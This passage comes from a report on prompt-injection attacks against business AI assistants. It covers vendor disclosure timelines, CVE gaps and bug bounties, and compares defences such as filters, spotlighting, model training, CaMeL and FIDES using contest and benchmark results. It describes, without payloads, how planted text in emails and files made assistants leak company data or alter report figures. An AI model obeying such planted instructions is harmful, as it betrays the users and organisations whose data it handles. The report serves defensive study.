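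These searches also reach back at most 30 days, while vendors and researchers often keep a flaw secret for months until it is fixed. When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, a customer with 30 days of records could examine only the last eight days before Microsoft closed the file route and the last twelve before it closed the Bing route. Records from before the code interpreter was repaired in September would be gone.

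### Easier methods or invisible thefts?

There may be no known victims because criminals have easier methods. The six flaws that CISA added to its catalogue on 10 February 2026 included ordinary ones in Windows and Word, which attackers were already using. Prompt injection is also unreliable, and a vendor can stop an attack overnight with one fix. Google similarly says that injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably.

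The absence of copied attacks on the web is consistent with this explanation but is weak evidence for it. Vendors had already fixed many of the flaws that researchers published in 2025, so attackers had little reason to copy those prompts. An attacker who wanted a particular company's data would also send the prompt by email or through a form, which Google's scan couldn't cover.

The other explanation is that thefts happened and nobody recognised them. The victim may see nothing more than a correct answer and a broken image. Even if stolen documents turn up later, investigators may blame a leaked password or a dishonest employee, especially if the assistant used that employee's permissions. This explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, since the absence of evidence would count in its favour.

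The first explanation probably accounts for most of the lack of reports. A campaign against thousands of companies would leave thousands of planted messages in mailboxes, and an employee or a mail filter would eventually catch one. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a few targeted thefts, each of which might need only one email. If Ruth's supplier had read its rivals' quotes and then offered a slightly lower price, she would probably have thought she was getting a good deal. Google expects attempts to become more frequent and sophisticated, because assistants are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

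## How have vendors answered reports and issued fixes?

Customers can't fix a SaaS assistant themselves, and they can rarely tell whether anyone exploited a flaw before the vendor fixed it, so they depend on how the vendor responds to people who report flaws. Notion fixed a leak about two weeks after the first report. PromptArmor published an attack on Rovo that still worked 74 days after it was reported, and Måløy published one on Word that still worked after 144 days.

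Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and wait before they publish, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. They often set a deadline. Måløy, for example, gave Microsoft 90 days and extended the deadline twice.

### How long the repairs took

Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft deployed its patch on 15 January 2026, according to diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. That is 52 days, not counting the day of the report. The table counts days the same way for the other attacks. A range means that only the month or period of the report or fix is known, and a blank cell means that the date or identifier is unknown.

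| Attack | Reported | Fixed | Days between | Identifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 | CVE-2025-32711 | Fixed |
| ShareLeak | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 | CVE-2026-21520 | Fixed |
| SearchLeak | | By 4 June 2026 | | CVE-2026-42824 | Fixed |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 | CVE-2026-78501 | Fixed |
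| ReLeak, generated file | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 | CVE-2026-124132 | Fixed |
| ReLeak, image | 29 July–20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 | CVE-2026-124115 | Fixed |
| Word attack | 6 March 2026 | | | | Open on 28 July 2026, after two partial fixes |
| GeminiJack | June 2025 | By November 2025 | | | Fixed |
| Slack AI | | 20 August 2024 | | | Patched, no details given |
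| Notion, January 2026 | 24 December 2025 | By 8 January 2026 | Up to 15 | | Fixed for document edits |
| Rovo, uploaded file | 23 May 2026 | | | None as of 8 August 2026 | Open on 5 August 2026 |
| RovoBlast | | 8 July 2026 | About eight months | None as of 8 August 2026 | Fixed |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 42 | | Fixed |
| SalesBleed | 1 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 78 | None | Fixed; a related change followed |

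The date of a fix depends partly on what counts as the flaw. Poireault writes that Salesforce's repair of its link filter on 18 August "remediated the issues" in SalesBleed, which is reasonable if the issue is the theft of customer data. But Zenity had also shown that an outsider could make the agent post in a company's Slack, and Zenity did not confirm that such posts required approval until 21 September, 112 days after its report.

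One team reported all three ReLeak flaws to Microsoft within about three weeks, but the repairs differed. Microsoft repaired the code interpreter first and has not said why. It may have done so because it had rated that flaw critical, or because a network connection from a supposedly isolated program is a familiar kind of error with a clear remedy.

The Word attack took the longest to fix of the cases with a known report date, and it used no outgoing connection that Microsoft could block. Microsoft released its first change after only 28 days, so it did not cause the delay by ignoring the report.

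These figures are a poor basis for ranking vendors. Copilot accounts for half the table partly because several security firms study it closely, and nobody outside the vendors knows how many reports were never published. The count also starts when a researcher reported the flaw, although customers may have been exposed for months before that.

Most of the researchers waited for a fix before publishing. Noma published ForcedLeak 17 days after Salesforce's fix, and Cato published ReLeak 18 days after Microsoft's last fix. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the SearchLeak patch to early June and Varonis' disclosure to 15 June. Slack released its patch on the day of publication, and Notion had a fix in place by the day after publication.

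### A repair that customers could not see

Atlassian quietly fixed RovoBlast on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and Varonis described the attack on 7 August. During those 30 days, Rovo's customers were safer but had no particular reason to look for suspicious links in their old email.

Vendors have a good reason to wait until a repair is complete before announcing a flaw, because an earlier announcement would also inform attackers. Once the repair has reached every server, that reason is much weaker, and customers could use the information to check their records before those records expire.

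Bugcrowd's record of the report is the best public evidence about the fix. The Hacker News considered that record stronger evidence than PromptArmor's account of the uploaded-file attack.

Microsoft handled ShareLeak more openly. According to MITRE, Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 30 December 2025, 16 days before the patch, and published the record on 22 January, a week after the patch. Customers could therefore learn that Copilot Studio had leaked information, and when Microsoft had acknowledged it, months before Capsule published the full details in April.

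### Why a cloud flaw may have no CVE

The CVE system developed around software that customers install. An administrator who sees a CVE can check whether the company runs an affected version and install the update. On a SaaS platform, the vendor does all of this. Many vendors therefore saw no need to issue a CVE number when customers did not need to act.

Large vendors assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products, as Microsoft did for ShareLeak. This makes sense because they know the software best, but it gives them considerable influence over whether a flaw enters the public record.

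In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not have to install a patch or take any other step. Under its older practice, the lack of any required customer action was a reason not to publish a CVE. Under the new one, the Microsoft Security Response Center published *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* for CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot, even though the notice's customer action field begins with "Not required".

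Under the policy, Microsoft promises a number only for critical flaws, so it can still fix less serious ones without telling anyone. The policy doesn't apply to other companies. The Hacker News searched the US National Vulnerability Database and CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws on 8 August 2026 and found neither Rovo attack.

### What customers lose without one

The most practical loss without a notice like Microsoft's is its one-line official statement of what customers need to do. After ForcedLeak, Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* told companies to apply Salesforce's patches "immediately". Salesforce itself said it had released patches to stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. An administrator reading both might well have wondered whether there was something to install or whether Salesforce had already done the work.

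Companies also use CVE numbers to track flaws. Security software matches the numbers against public databases, and a risk manager can ask a supplier for every CVE in a product over the past year. Such a list for Rovo would have omitted both attacks in the table. An auditor who didn't read security news might have concluded that Rovo had a better record than Copilot, when Microsoft had simply published more.

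CISA's catalogue also identifies flaws by CVE number, so SalesBleed could not have appeared there without first getting one, even if criminals had used it. Its absence is therefore not evidence that it went unused.

When a flaw has no CVE, its only severity score often comes from the company that found it, as with the 9.4 that Noma gave ForcedLeak. The finder knows the attack well but benefits from the attention a high score brings, while the vendor has an incentive to rate the flaw lower. When two scores are public, as with SearchLeak's 6.5 and 7.5, readers can at least see the disagreement.

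A CVE record can still contain very little detail. The whole summary in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is that "AI command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. It leaves out which Copilot feature was affected, what data was at risk and how the attacker's text got in. Microsoft's wording also varies. It describes ShareLeak as an exposure of sensitive information and SearchLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. A count of prompt injection flaws based on a search for one of these phrases would miss the others.

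Some of the standard fields in a vulnerability record make little sense for a cloud service. ShareLeak's record has a dash in place of a version number because Copilot Studio customers don't choose a version. STAR Labs gives CVE-2026-26133 a 0.43% chance of exploitation within 30 days, as estimated in June 2026. Such forecasts help companies decide which of their own machines to update first, but they are of little use once a vendor has fixed the only copy of the software that an attacker can reach.

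The records may also appear late. Faisal found that two of the three ReLeak entries were still missing about three weeks after Microsoft's last fix.

### A report closed as "not applicable"

PromptArmor reported the Notion attack through HackerOne, another platform that handles such reports for software companies. According to Breached.Company's timeline, PromptArmor sent its report on 24 December 2025 and resubmitted it the same day after being asked for a different format. The report was closed as "Not Applicable" on 29 December. PromptArmor published on 7 January, and by 8 January Notion had confirmed the flaw and fixed the document editor.

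Breached.Company presents this as Notion rejecting a valid report and acting only under public pressure. Notion does seem to have acted only under pressure, but saying it rejected the report is a little harsh, because HackerOne closed the report before Notion's own security team knew about it. Still, Notion chose to let another company sort its reports, so it was responsible for making sure serious ones got through.

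PromptArmor published its article nine days after the report was closed, and probably nobody was working on the flaw during that time. Notion then fixed it in about a day, so it could very likely have protected its customers before New Year if the right engineer had seen the report.

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had a similar flaw that month and handled it much better. It treated the report as a security incident and switched off the vulnerable features while it worked on a fix. Breached.Company says PromptArmor ranked this response "in the top percentile" of those it had seen. Turning off a feature annoys customers, but a SaaS vendor can do it for everyone at once, and it protects them even when the fix takes weeks.

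### "Intended behavior"

Slack first told PromptArmor that members are supposed to be able to search public channels. This was true, and it shows why prompt injection reports are generally difficult to assess. Security teams usually check whether someone bypassed an access rule, and the Slack attack did not involve bypassing one.

In a later statement to ITPro, Slack instead called the problem an "issue" that could have led someone to share sensitive data, and promised to notify customers if it discovered unauthorised access. The statement began with PromptArmor's 20 August article and left out Slack's earlier reply. Slack deserves credit for patching the flaw that day, but it never publicly explained why intended behaviour needed a patch.

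A better test for such reports is whether an outsider's text can produce a result the user did not ask for and would have refused. The Slack AI link containing a private key clearly meets that test. The halved revenue figures in Måløy's Word document also meet it, although no data left the company.

### Whose configuration was at fault?

Some vendors accept that an attack works but say the customer set up the product badly. ServiceNow's reply to AppOmni is the clearest example.

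Salesforce customers decide which records an agent can query and which actions it can take, so the damage from a planted lead depends partly on their choices. But Salesforce changed its defaults after PipeLeak so that agents had to ask before sending emails, and after SalesBleed so that they also had to ask before posting in Slack. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that configuration is solely the customer's responsibility, because they made even customers who had never opened the settings page safer.

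Vendors can fairly blame the configuration when someone has deliberately turned off a protection. Cursor's auto-run mode is a reasonable example, because a developer has to choose it. The argument is much weaker for a default setting, or one whose effect an ordinary administrator could not have predicted. Rovo's web-search switch is one such setting, since PromptArmor reports that it did not stop the uploaded-file attack.

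### No answer, or no repair

Atlassian assigned a case number to PromptArmor's report of the uploaded-file attack after two days. PromptArmor asked for updates on 4 June and 29 July, and says it got no reply before it published. Neither PromptArmor nor Rovo's customers could have known whether Atlassian was working on the problem during that time.

Microsoft handled the Word attack differently, though both flaws were still open at publication. It replied to Måløy after three days and confirmed the behaviour after 25. Its product teams also had continuing technical discussions with him, and he thanks them at the start of his article. Microsoft's customers were no better protected, but Måløy could tell them accurately what Microsoft had tried and why it had not been enough.

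Salesforce acknowledged the ForcedLeak report after three days. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* notes in its timeline that Salesforce's security team does not give dates for its fixes. That makes it harder for a researcher to judge whether waiting another month to publish would help anyone.

A vendor can also acknowledge a flaw and then release a new product that contains it. Breached.Company reports that Johann Rehberger told Anthropic on 25 October 2025 how planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic acknowledged the problem but did not fix it. Eighty days later it launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, and within two days PromptArmor had used the same method to steal files from it. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork access to local files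 with sensitive information. Many users would have found this advice hard to follow, because Cowork was sold partly as a way to organise their files.

### One vulnerability or many?

According to Måløy's timeline, he got past Microsoft's first change with a new prompt and reported this as a separate case, for which Microsoft opened a new file the next day. This separate handling matters for what "fixed" means.

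A vendor that treats each wording of an attack as a separate vulnerability can truthfully close one case after another while the attack continues to work in other wordings. Defining the vulnerability as the model's tendency to follow planted text would leave every case open, because nobody knows how to remove that tendency completely. Neither definition does much to help a customer decide whether it is safe to attach a supplier's file.

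Defining the flaw by its path and result would be more useful. The Word attack, for example, might be defined as text hidden in a source document changing figures in a new one without the user's knowledge. Microsoft could then test many wordings of the attack and report how many still worked. Customers could understand the result, and a researcher with a new prompt would be adding evidence to an existing case.

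### What bug bounties pay for

Many software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, a practice known as a bug bounty. Atlassian paid $6,000 for RovoBlast, which is rated P2 in Bugcrowd's record, the second-highest of five priority levels. OpenAI paid Zenity $1,111 for the attack on ChatGPT's connectors. Both attacks could expose a company's private files, so the payments appear to depend more on each company's own rules than on a shared estimate of the harm.

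Bug bounty rules have to separate prompt injection that harms someone from the far more common kind, in which a person gets a chatbot to misbehave in their own conversation. Google based the distinction on an attack's effect when it opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, which offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. Eligible attacks included planted instructions that unlock a victim's front door or send the attacker a summary of the victim's email. Google asked people to report offensive or false answers through the product's feedback tools instead. Microsoft's Copilot bounty similarly excluded prompt injection that had no security impact on anyone except the attacker.

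This distinction is sensible, and under it the attacks in this comparison should earn a reward. But a reviewer has to apply it to each report and can easily miss the difference. A video of an assistant following a strange sentence in a CV looks much like a video of a user playing around with a chatbot. The reviewer has to notice that the sentence came from someone other than the user and that a browser has just contacted an unfamiliar server.

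RovoBlast was probably easier to judge because it included a type of flaw that web security specialists already knew, in which a link makes a page act without asking the user. The uploaded-file attack relied on Rovo obeying text in a document. Both attacks could leak the same tickets and pages, but only the link attack has a published fix and a known payment. Two cases can't establish a pattern, especially since PromptArmor may not have sought a bounty. Still, it would make sense for a researcher who wants a quick answer to start with the ordinary software error in the chain.

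### The vendors' side

Vendors' best argument is that a server-side fix reaches every customer at once. Customers did not have to install anything when Microsoft repaired the code interpreter on 17 September, whereas copies of Anthropic's Slack server remained on customers' machines after Anthropic stopped maintaining it. A flaw that takes 50 days to fix on a cloud service may therefore expose customers for less time than one patched after ten days, if half of them wait a year to install the patch.

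Vendors can fairly point out that some reports depend on unlikely conditions. The attack on Salesforce's Einstein needed a tool that the product did not include by default, and the Slack attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. Security teams have limited time, so it is reasonable for them to deal first with attacks that any stranger can carry out by email. That justifies handling other reports later, but not closing them or leaving them unanswered.

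Sometimes a vendor may not have known about an attack before it was published. PromptArmor published an attack on Bob, IBM's coding agent, in January 2026, while the product was still in a closed test. IBM said it could find no record that anyone had notified it directly. Breached.Company lists this as an "awareness failure" by IBM but gives no date for a private report. If PromptArmor didn't make one, it deserves at least part of the criticism.

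The hardest disputes arise when a researcher's deadline passes before there is a working fix. Microsoft asked Måløy on 8 June to move publication to 15 July, and he agreed. He had published the first two articles in his series only after Microsoft had fixed the flaws they described. For the third, he concluded that waiting longer would not produce a fix, because two attempts, including a new model, had failed.

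A disclosure deadline is meant to make a vendor finish a fix it knows how to make. When the vendor has no fix, the case for publishing has to rest on what customers gain. Måløy conceded that nothing customers could do would fully solve the problem. But they could check files from outside the company before giving them to Copilot, and few had any reason to do so before 28 July.

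## Which technical defences work, and how well?

The maker of an assistant can interrupt an attack when the planted text arrives, when the model reads it, when the assistant tries to act on it, or when data is about to leave. Most defences that are easy to add only make an attack less likely to succeed. A few designs can rule out some attacks, but assistants built that way complete fewer of the tasks people give them.

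### Closing an exit

The narrowest defence removes one route by which an assistant's output can reach an outside server, for example by deleting links or refusing to load images. Ordinary code can do this, so an attacker can't override it with injected instructions, as they might with a language model. Users usually lose little more than a picture or a link preview.

Blocking one route by which data can leave the company stops every attack that depends on that route, but not attacks that use a different one, as the later attacks on Copilot showed. It also can't prevent harm inside the company, such as the halved figures in Måløy's Word reports.

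### Two studies with attackers who adapt

The other defences are harder to measure because the result depends on who is attacking. A fixed test replays a stored list of attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies a particular defence and keeps revising the attack until it succeeds or they give up.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. A contestant wrote an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant a fixed question, such as a request to summarise recent mail. The contestant succeeded if the assistant sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest of four levels, the assistant first had to find the contestant's email through a search, and the message had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email. Contestants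 knew which defences they faced but couldn't see the assistant's answers.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded. That figure includes failed attempts by teams that later succeeded, so the researchers also counted how many teams eventually beat each defence. The table gives the share of teams that did so at the hardest level with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and, across all levels, the average number of failed attempts before a team's first success.

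| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the text | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences, ten meant to stop prompt injection and two meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that proposed wordings, scored how well each one did and revised the best. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers on the majority of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

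The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see the filter's confidence scores. Someone emailing a company from outside gets no such feedback, but can often subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account, as several of the researchers who attacked Copilot and Gemini did. Adaptive tests are therefore a better guide than fixed tests to what a determined attacker could achieve, though fixed tests better indicate what a careless one would.

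### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, is meant to help the model tell a user's request from outside text. In LLMail-Inject, the software wrapped the emails in markers with a random ending and replaced the spaces with a short random string. It told the model not to follow any instructions in text marked this way. An attacker who doesn't know the random parts can't easily fake the end of the marked passage.

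The technique adds little overhead because it needs no extra model, and it does well in fixed tests. Nasr and colleagues tried it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while reading planted text. The benchmark's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search for attacks raised the success rate to more than 95%, and people in the contest found 265 attacks that worked. Results were similar for "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task.

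These results fit the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that labels have limited influence on how a model treats a passage. Spotlighting can also confuse a weak model. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, resisted almost every attack when it had to read many altered emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspected that it couldn't cope with the formatting, in which case it would also be of little use as an assistant.

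### Filters that look for injections

A filter checks text before the model acts on it and blocks anything suspicious. The simplest kind is a classifier that analyses only the wording, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, which the contest used. The organisers later reran two versions of Prompt Shield on first-phase emails that had triggered the assistant's email tool, and the two versions caught 60% and 68% of them. On the harder second-phase emails, they caught 42% and 49%.

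Two other filters in the contest did better because they considered more than the wording. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text, to see whether its task has changed. It caught 76% to 95% of the first-phase emails, depending on the underlying model. The best filter was an ordinary language model that the organisers asked to judge whether each email contained an injection, and it caught 99.4%.

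Yet nearly a third of the teams eventually got past that judge at the hardest level. A filter that catches 99.4% of a stored collection of attacks can still fail against an attacker who can send 500 emails and learn from the results.

The contest also suggests that filters help even when an email gets past them. Emails that a filter flagged would have triggered the assistant's email tool in about 19% of cases, compared with only 4% for emails that escaped detection. Some of the undetected emails were probably weak attempts, but wording mild enough to pass for office mail is plausibly also less likely to trigger the tool.

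Nasr and colleagues bypassed three filters, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

The main drawback of filters is false alarms. The contest's organisers set theirs to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. At a 5% rate, the assistant would ignore about five emails a day for an employee who gets 100 harmless ones. Using a language model to judge every email also costs much more than running a small classifier.

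A newer approach, *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), tests how outside text affects what the agent does. It reruns the agent's next step with the suspicious content cleaned up, without carrying out any action. If the agent no longer tries to send an email, for example, the outside text was probably the cause. AgentSentry then removes the instructions from that text and lets the agent continue. None of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded in the main tests, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks while under attack. The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 5%.

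That result is promising, but an older defence called MELON also ran the agent twice and compared the results. Nasr and colleagues beat it 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% with that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues ran their own adaptive tests on AgentSentry, but attacks by outsiders trying to break it would be a harder test.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

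A developer can also train the model to give instructions in outside text less authority than the user's. This adds no steps for users and protects every product that uses the model, though it is harder to tell how well.

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of AgentDojo's stored attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap when they replayed contest emails on models that hadn't been in the contest. SecAlign followed the injected instructions in 32% of the emails. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed them in about 23%, even though nobody had adapted the emails to it and it had failed at most 0.2% of the time on other agent benchmarks.

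Newer models resist better. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write 500 new attacks based on the contestants' techniques, and only 2% worked on GPT-5.2. Developers also report injection rates in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's safety tests:

| Model and date of the figures | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
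| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Instructions hidden in content | 2.87% |

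The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and the Fable 5 figure from Digital Applied (2026). Digital Applied also gives 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8 on the same coding test. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

Direct attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded much less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the more relevant one for a company whose assistant reads strangers' email.

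Google's Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be unusually resistant to prompt injection, though not immune. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing complex company work, describes itself as the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against the model. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

These rates can't be used to rank the three developers, because each used its own tests. They also aren't the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures. The setting matters a lot, since Opus 4.6 never failed in one test but failed more than one time in six in the other.

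Automated attackers are improving too. In a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, human contestants collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. OpenAI later built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Developers may be able to use such programs to train more resistant models. Nasr and colleagues point out that training an image-recognition model against stored attacks gave little lasting protection, and that it helped only when developers generated new attacks during training.

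Even a much better model may not be enough for a particular product, as Måløy found when his Word attack survived Microsoft's upgrade.

### Why a 1% success rate may be too high

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and the chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%.

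In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls a 99% success rate for defences "a failing grade" in application security, because an email costs almost nothing to send. He argues that if the standard protections for websites failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into the sites in moments.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. A 1% average could mean that the attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. Repeating it in one of the 99 would then gain nothing, while an attacker who knew the weak scenario would need only one try. The Opus 4.6 results show a milder version of this. At 17.8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time, but in the test, 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. The attack evidently kept failing in some scenarios however often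 it was repeated.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, because someone who learns from each failure has better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. If an attacker sends one email to 100 companies that use the same assistant, it may work at nearly all of them or at none. The chance of at least one victim is lower than 63%, but the expected number of victims is still one, because the rare success would hit many companies at once.

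A low attack success rate still has some value if the defender notices the failed attempts. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Hundreds of odd emails to one mailbox should attract attention, but the company would not notice attempts that the attacker makes on their own account.

### Asking the user to confirm

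A confirmation step is meant to let a person stop an action if the model has been fooled. It helps only if the software waits for the person's answer, which Notion's did not do, and the person understands the question, unlike the victim in SafeBreach's attack.

Neither LLMail-Inject nor *The Attacker Moves Second* tested user confirmation, so it has no success rate to compare with those of the other defences. It also requires the user's attention. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

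A user would probably read a confirmation request carefully if the assistant sent one a week, but would soon click "yes" without looking if it sent one before every email. To ask rarely, the assistant has to identify which actions are unusual, such as sending an email to an address that came from a stranger's message. Most assistants no longer track where each piece of text came from once it is all in one context.

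### Designs that separate instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe. They propose restricting the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways of doing this:

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What planted text can still do |
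|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the choice of action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change what an action contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that model misjudge its own document |
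| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Change a value that the second model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside text arrives | Change the content that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, if it is in material that remains |

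The stricter patterns suit narrow jobs. A customer service bot that can only send people to the right settings page could use an action selector, which no review or email could hijack. Ruth's assistant couldn't work that way, because she wants it to tell her what the supplier wrote.

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. One model plans the actions and never sees outside text, which a second model reads. The planning model handles placeholders, such as "the address in the email", and ordinary software fills in the real values just before the action runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that planted text can't choose a new action but can still change the values used in a planned one. If the assistant has been asked to send a file, for example, planted text can make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of the real one, and the file then goes to the attacker.

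### A request passing through CaMeL

CaMeL, which the Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2025, closes that gap by recording the source of each piece of data. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to send a brake drawing to the address in the cable maker's latest email. The planning model receives only her request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then runs the program step by step and labels each result.

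| Step | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email | The supplier's message, including any planted text | Untrusted, from outside |
| Have the reading model extract the address | An address, which may be the attacker's | Untrusted, because it came from the email |
| Fetch the drawing | The file | Company data, with a list of who may read it |
| Send the drawing to the address | CaMeL checks the labels before the email tool runs | |

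CaMeL blocks the attack in the fourth step. It doesn't try to detect whether the planted text has fooled the reading model in the second, which may happen. The rule in Willison's example allows emails only to trusted recipients. CaMeL lets the drawing go out if Ruth's company has approved the extracted address. Otherwise, it stops and can ask her.

The rule works however the attacker words the email, because no language model applies it. But it treats an attacker's address the same as an honest supplier's new one, so Ruth has to tell them apart. CaMeL gives her fewer and better questions, with the doubtful item already identified.

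In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) wrote that CaMeL seemed "an important advance". Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. CaMeL's developers wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and users may still tire of being asked to approve actions.

### What Microsoft's FIDES stopped, and what it cost

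*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system built at Microsoft. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. If Ruth and Omar may read a contract, and Omar and Lena may read a price list, a summary of both may go only to Omar.

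Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an important action only if untrusted text did not influence the choice of action. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it. The researchers also suggest a stricter rule for messages, which requires even the recipient's name to come from a trusted source. Under that rule, FIDES would refuse Ruth's request about the drawing.

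FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context, but some tasks depend on the content of that text. For example, a user might ask for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can have an isolated model check each email and return only yes or no to the planning model. An attacker could still cause a false yes, and so a false appointment, but couldn't use that answer to pass new instructions to the planning model.

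On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. The table shows how many tasks each kind of agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
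| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The policies usually reduced task completion less for FIDES than for an ordinary agent, but the reduction was still large. Some of it came from the model's limitations. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and the models of late 2026 would probably do better still. Other losses come from the design. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

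The zero should also be read with caution, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels couldn't miss one. A company would have to decide which fields to distrust without seeing the attacks first. If it gets the labels and policies right, though, an attacker gains little by rewording an email, which is an advantage over filters and training. The remaining risk is mostly tampering with text. For example, Costa and colleagues note that an email could still make the isolated model return an empty summary.

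### The layers in Microsoft's and Google's products

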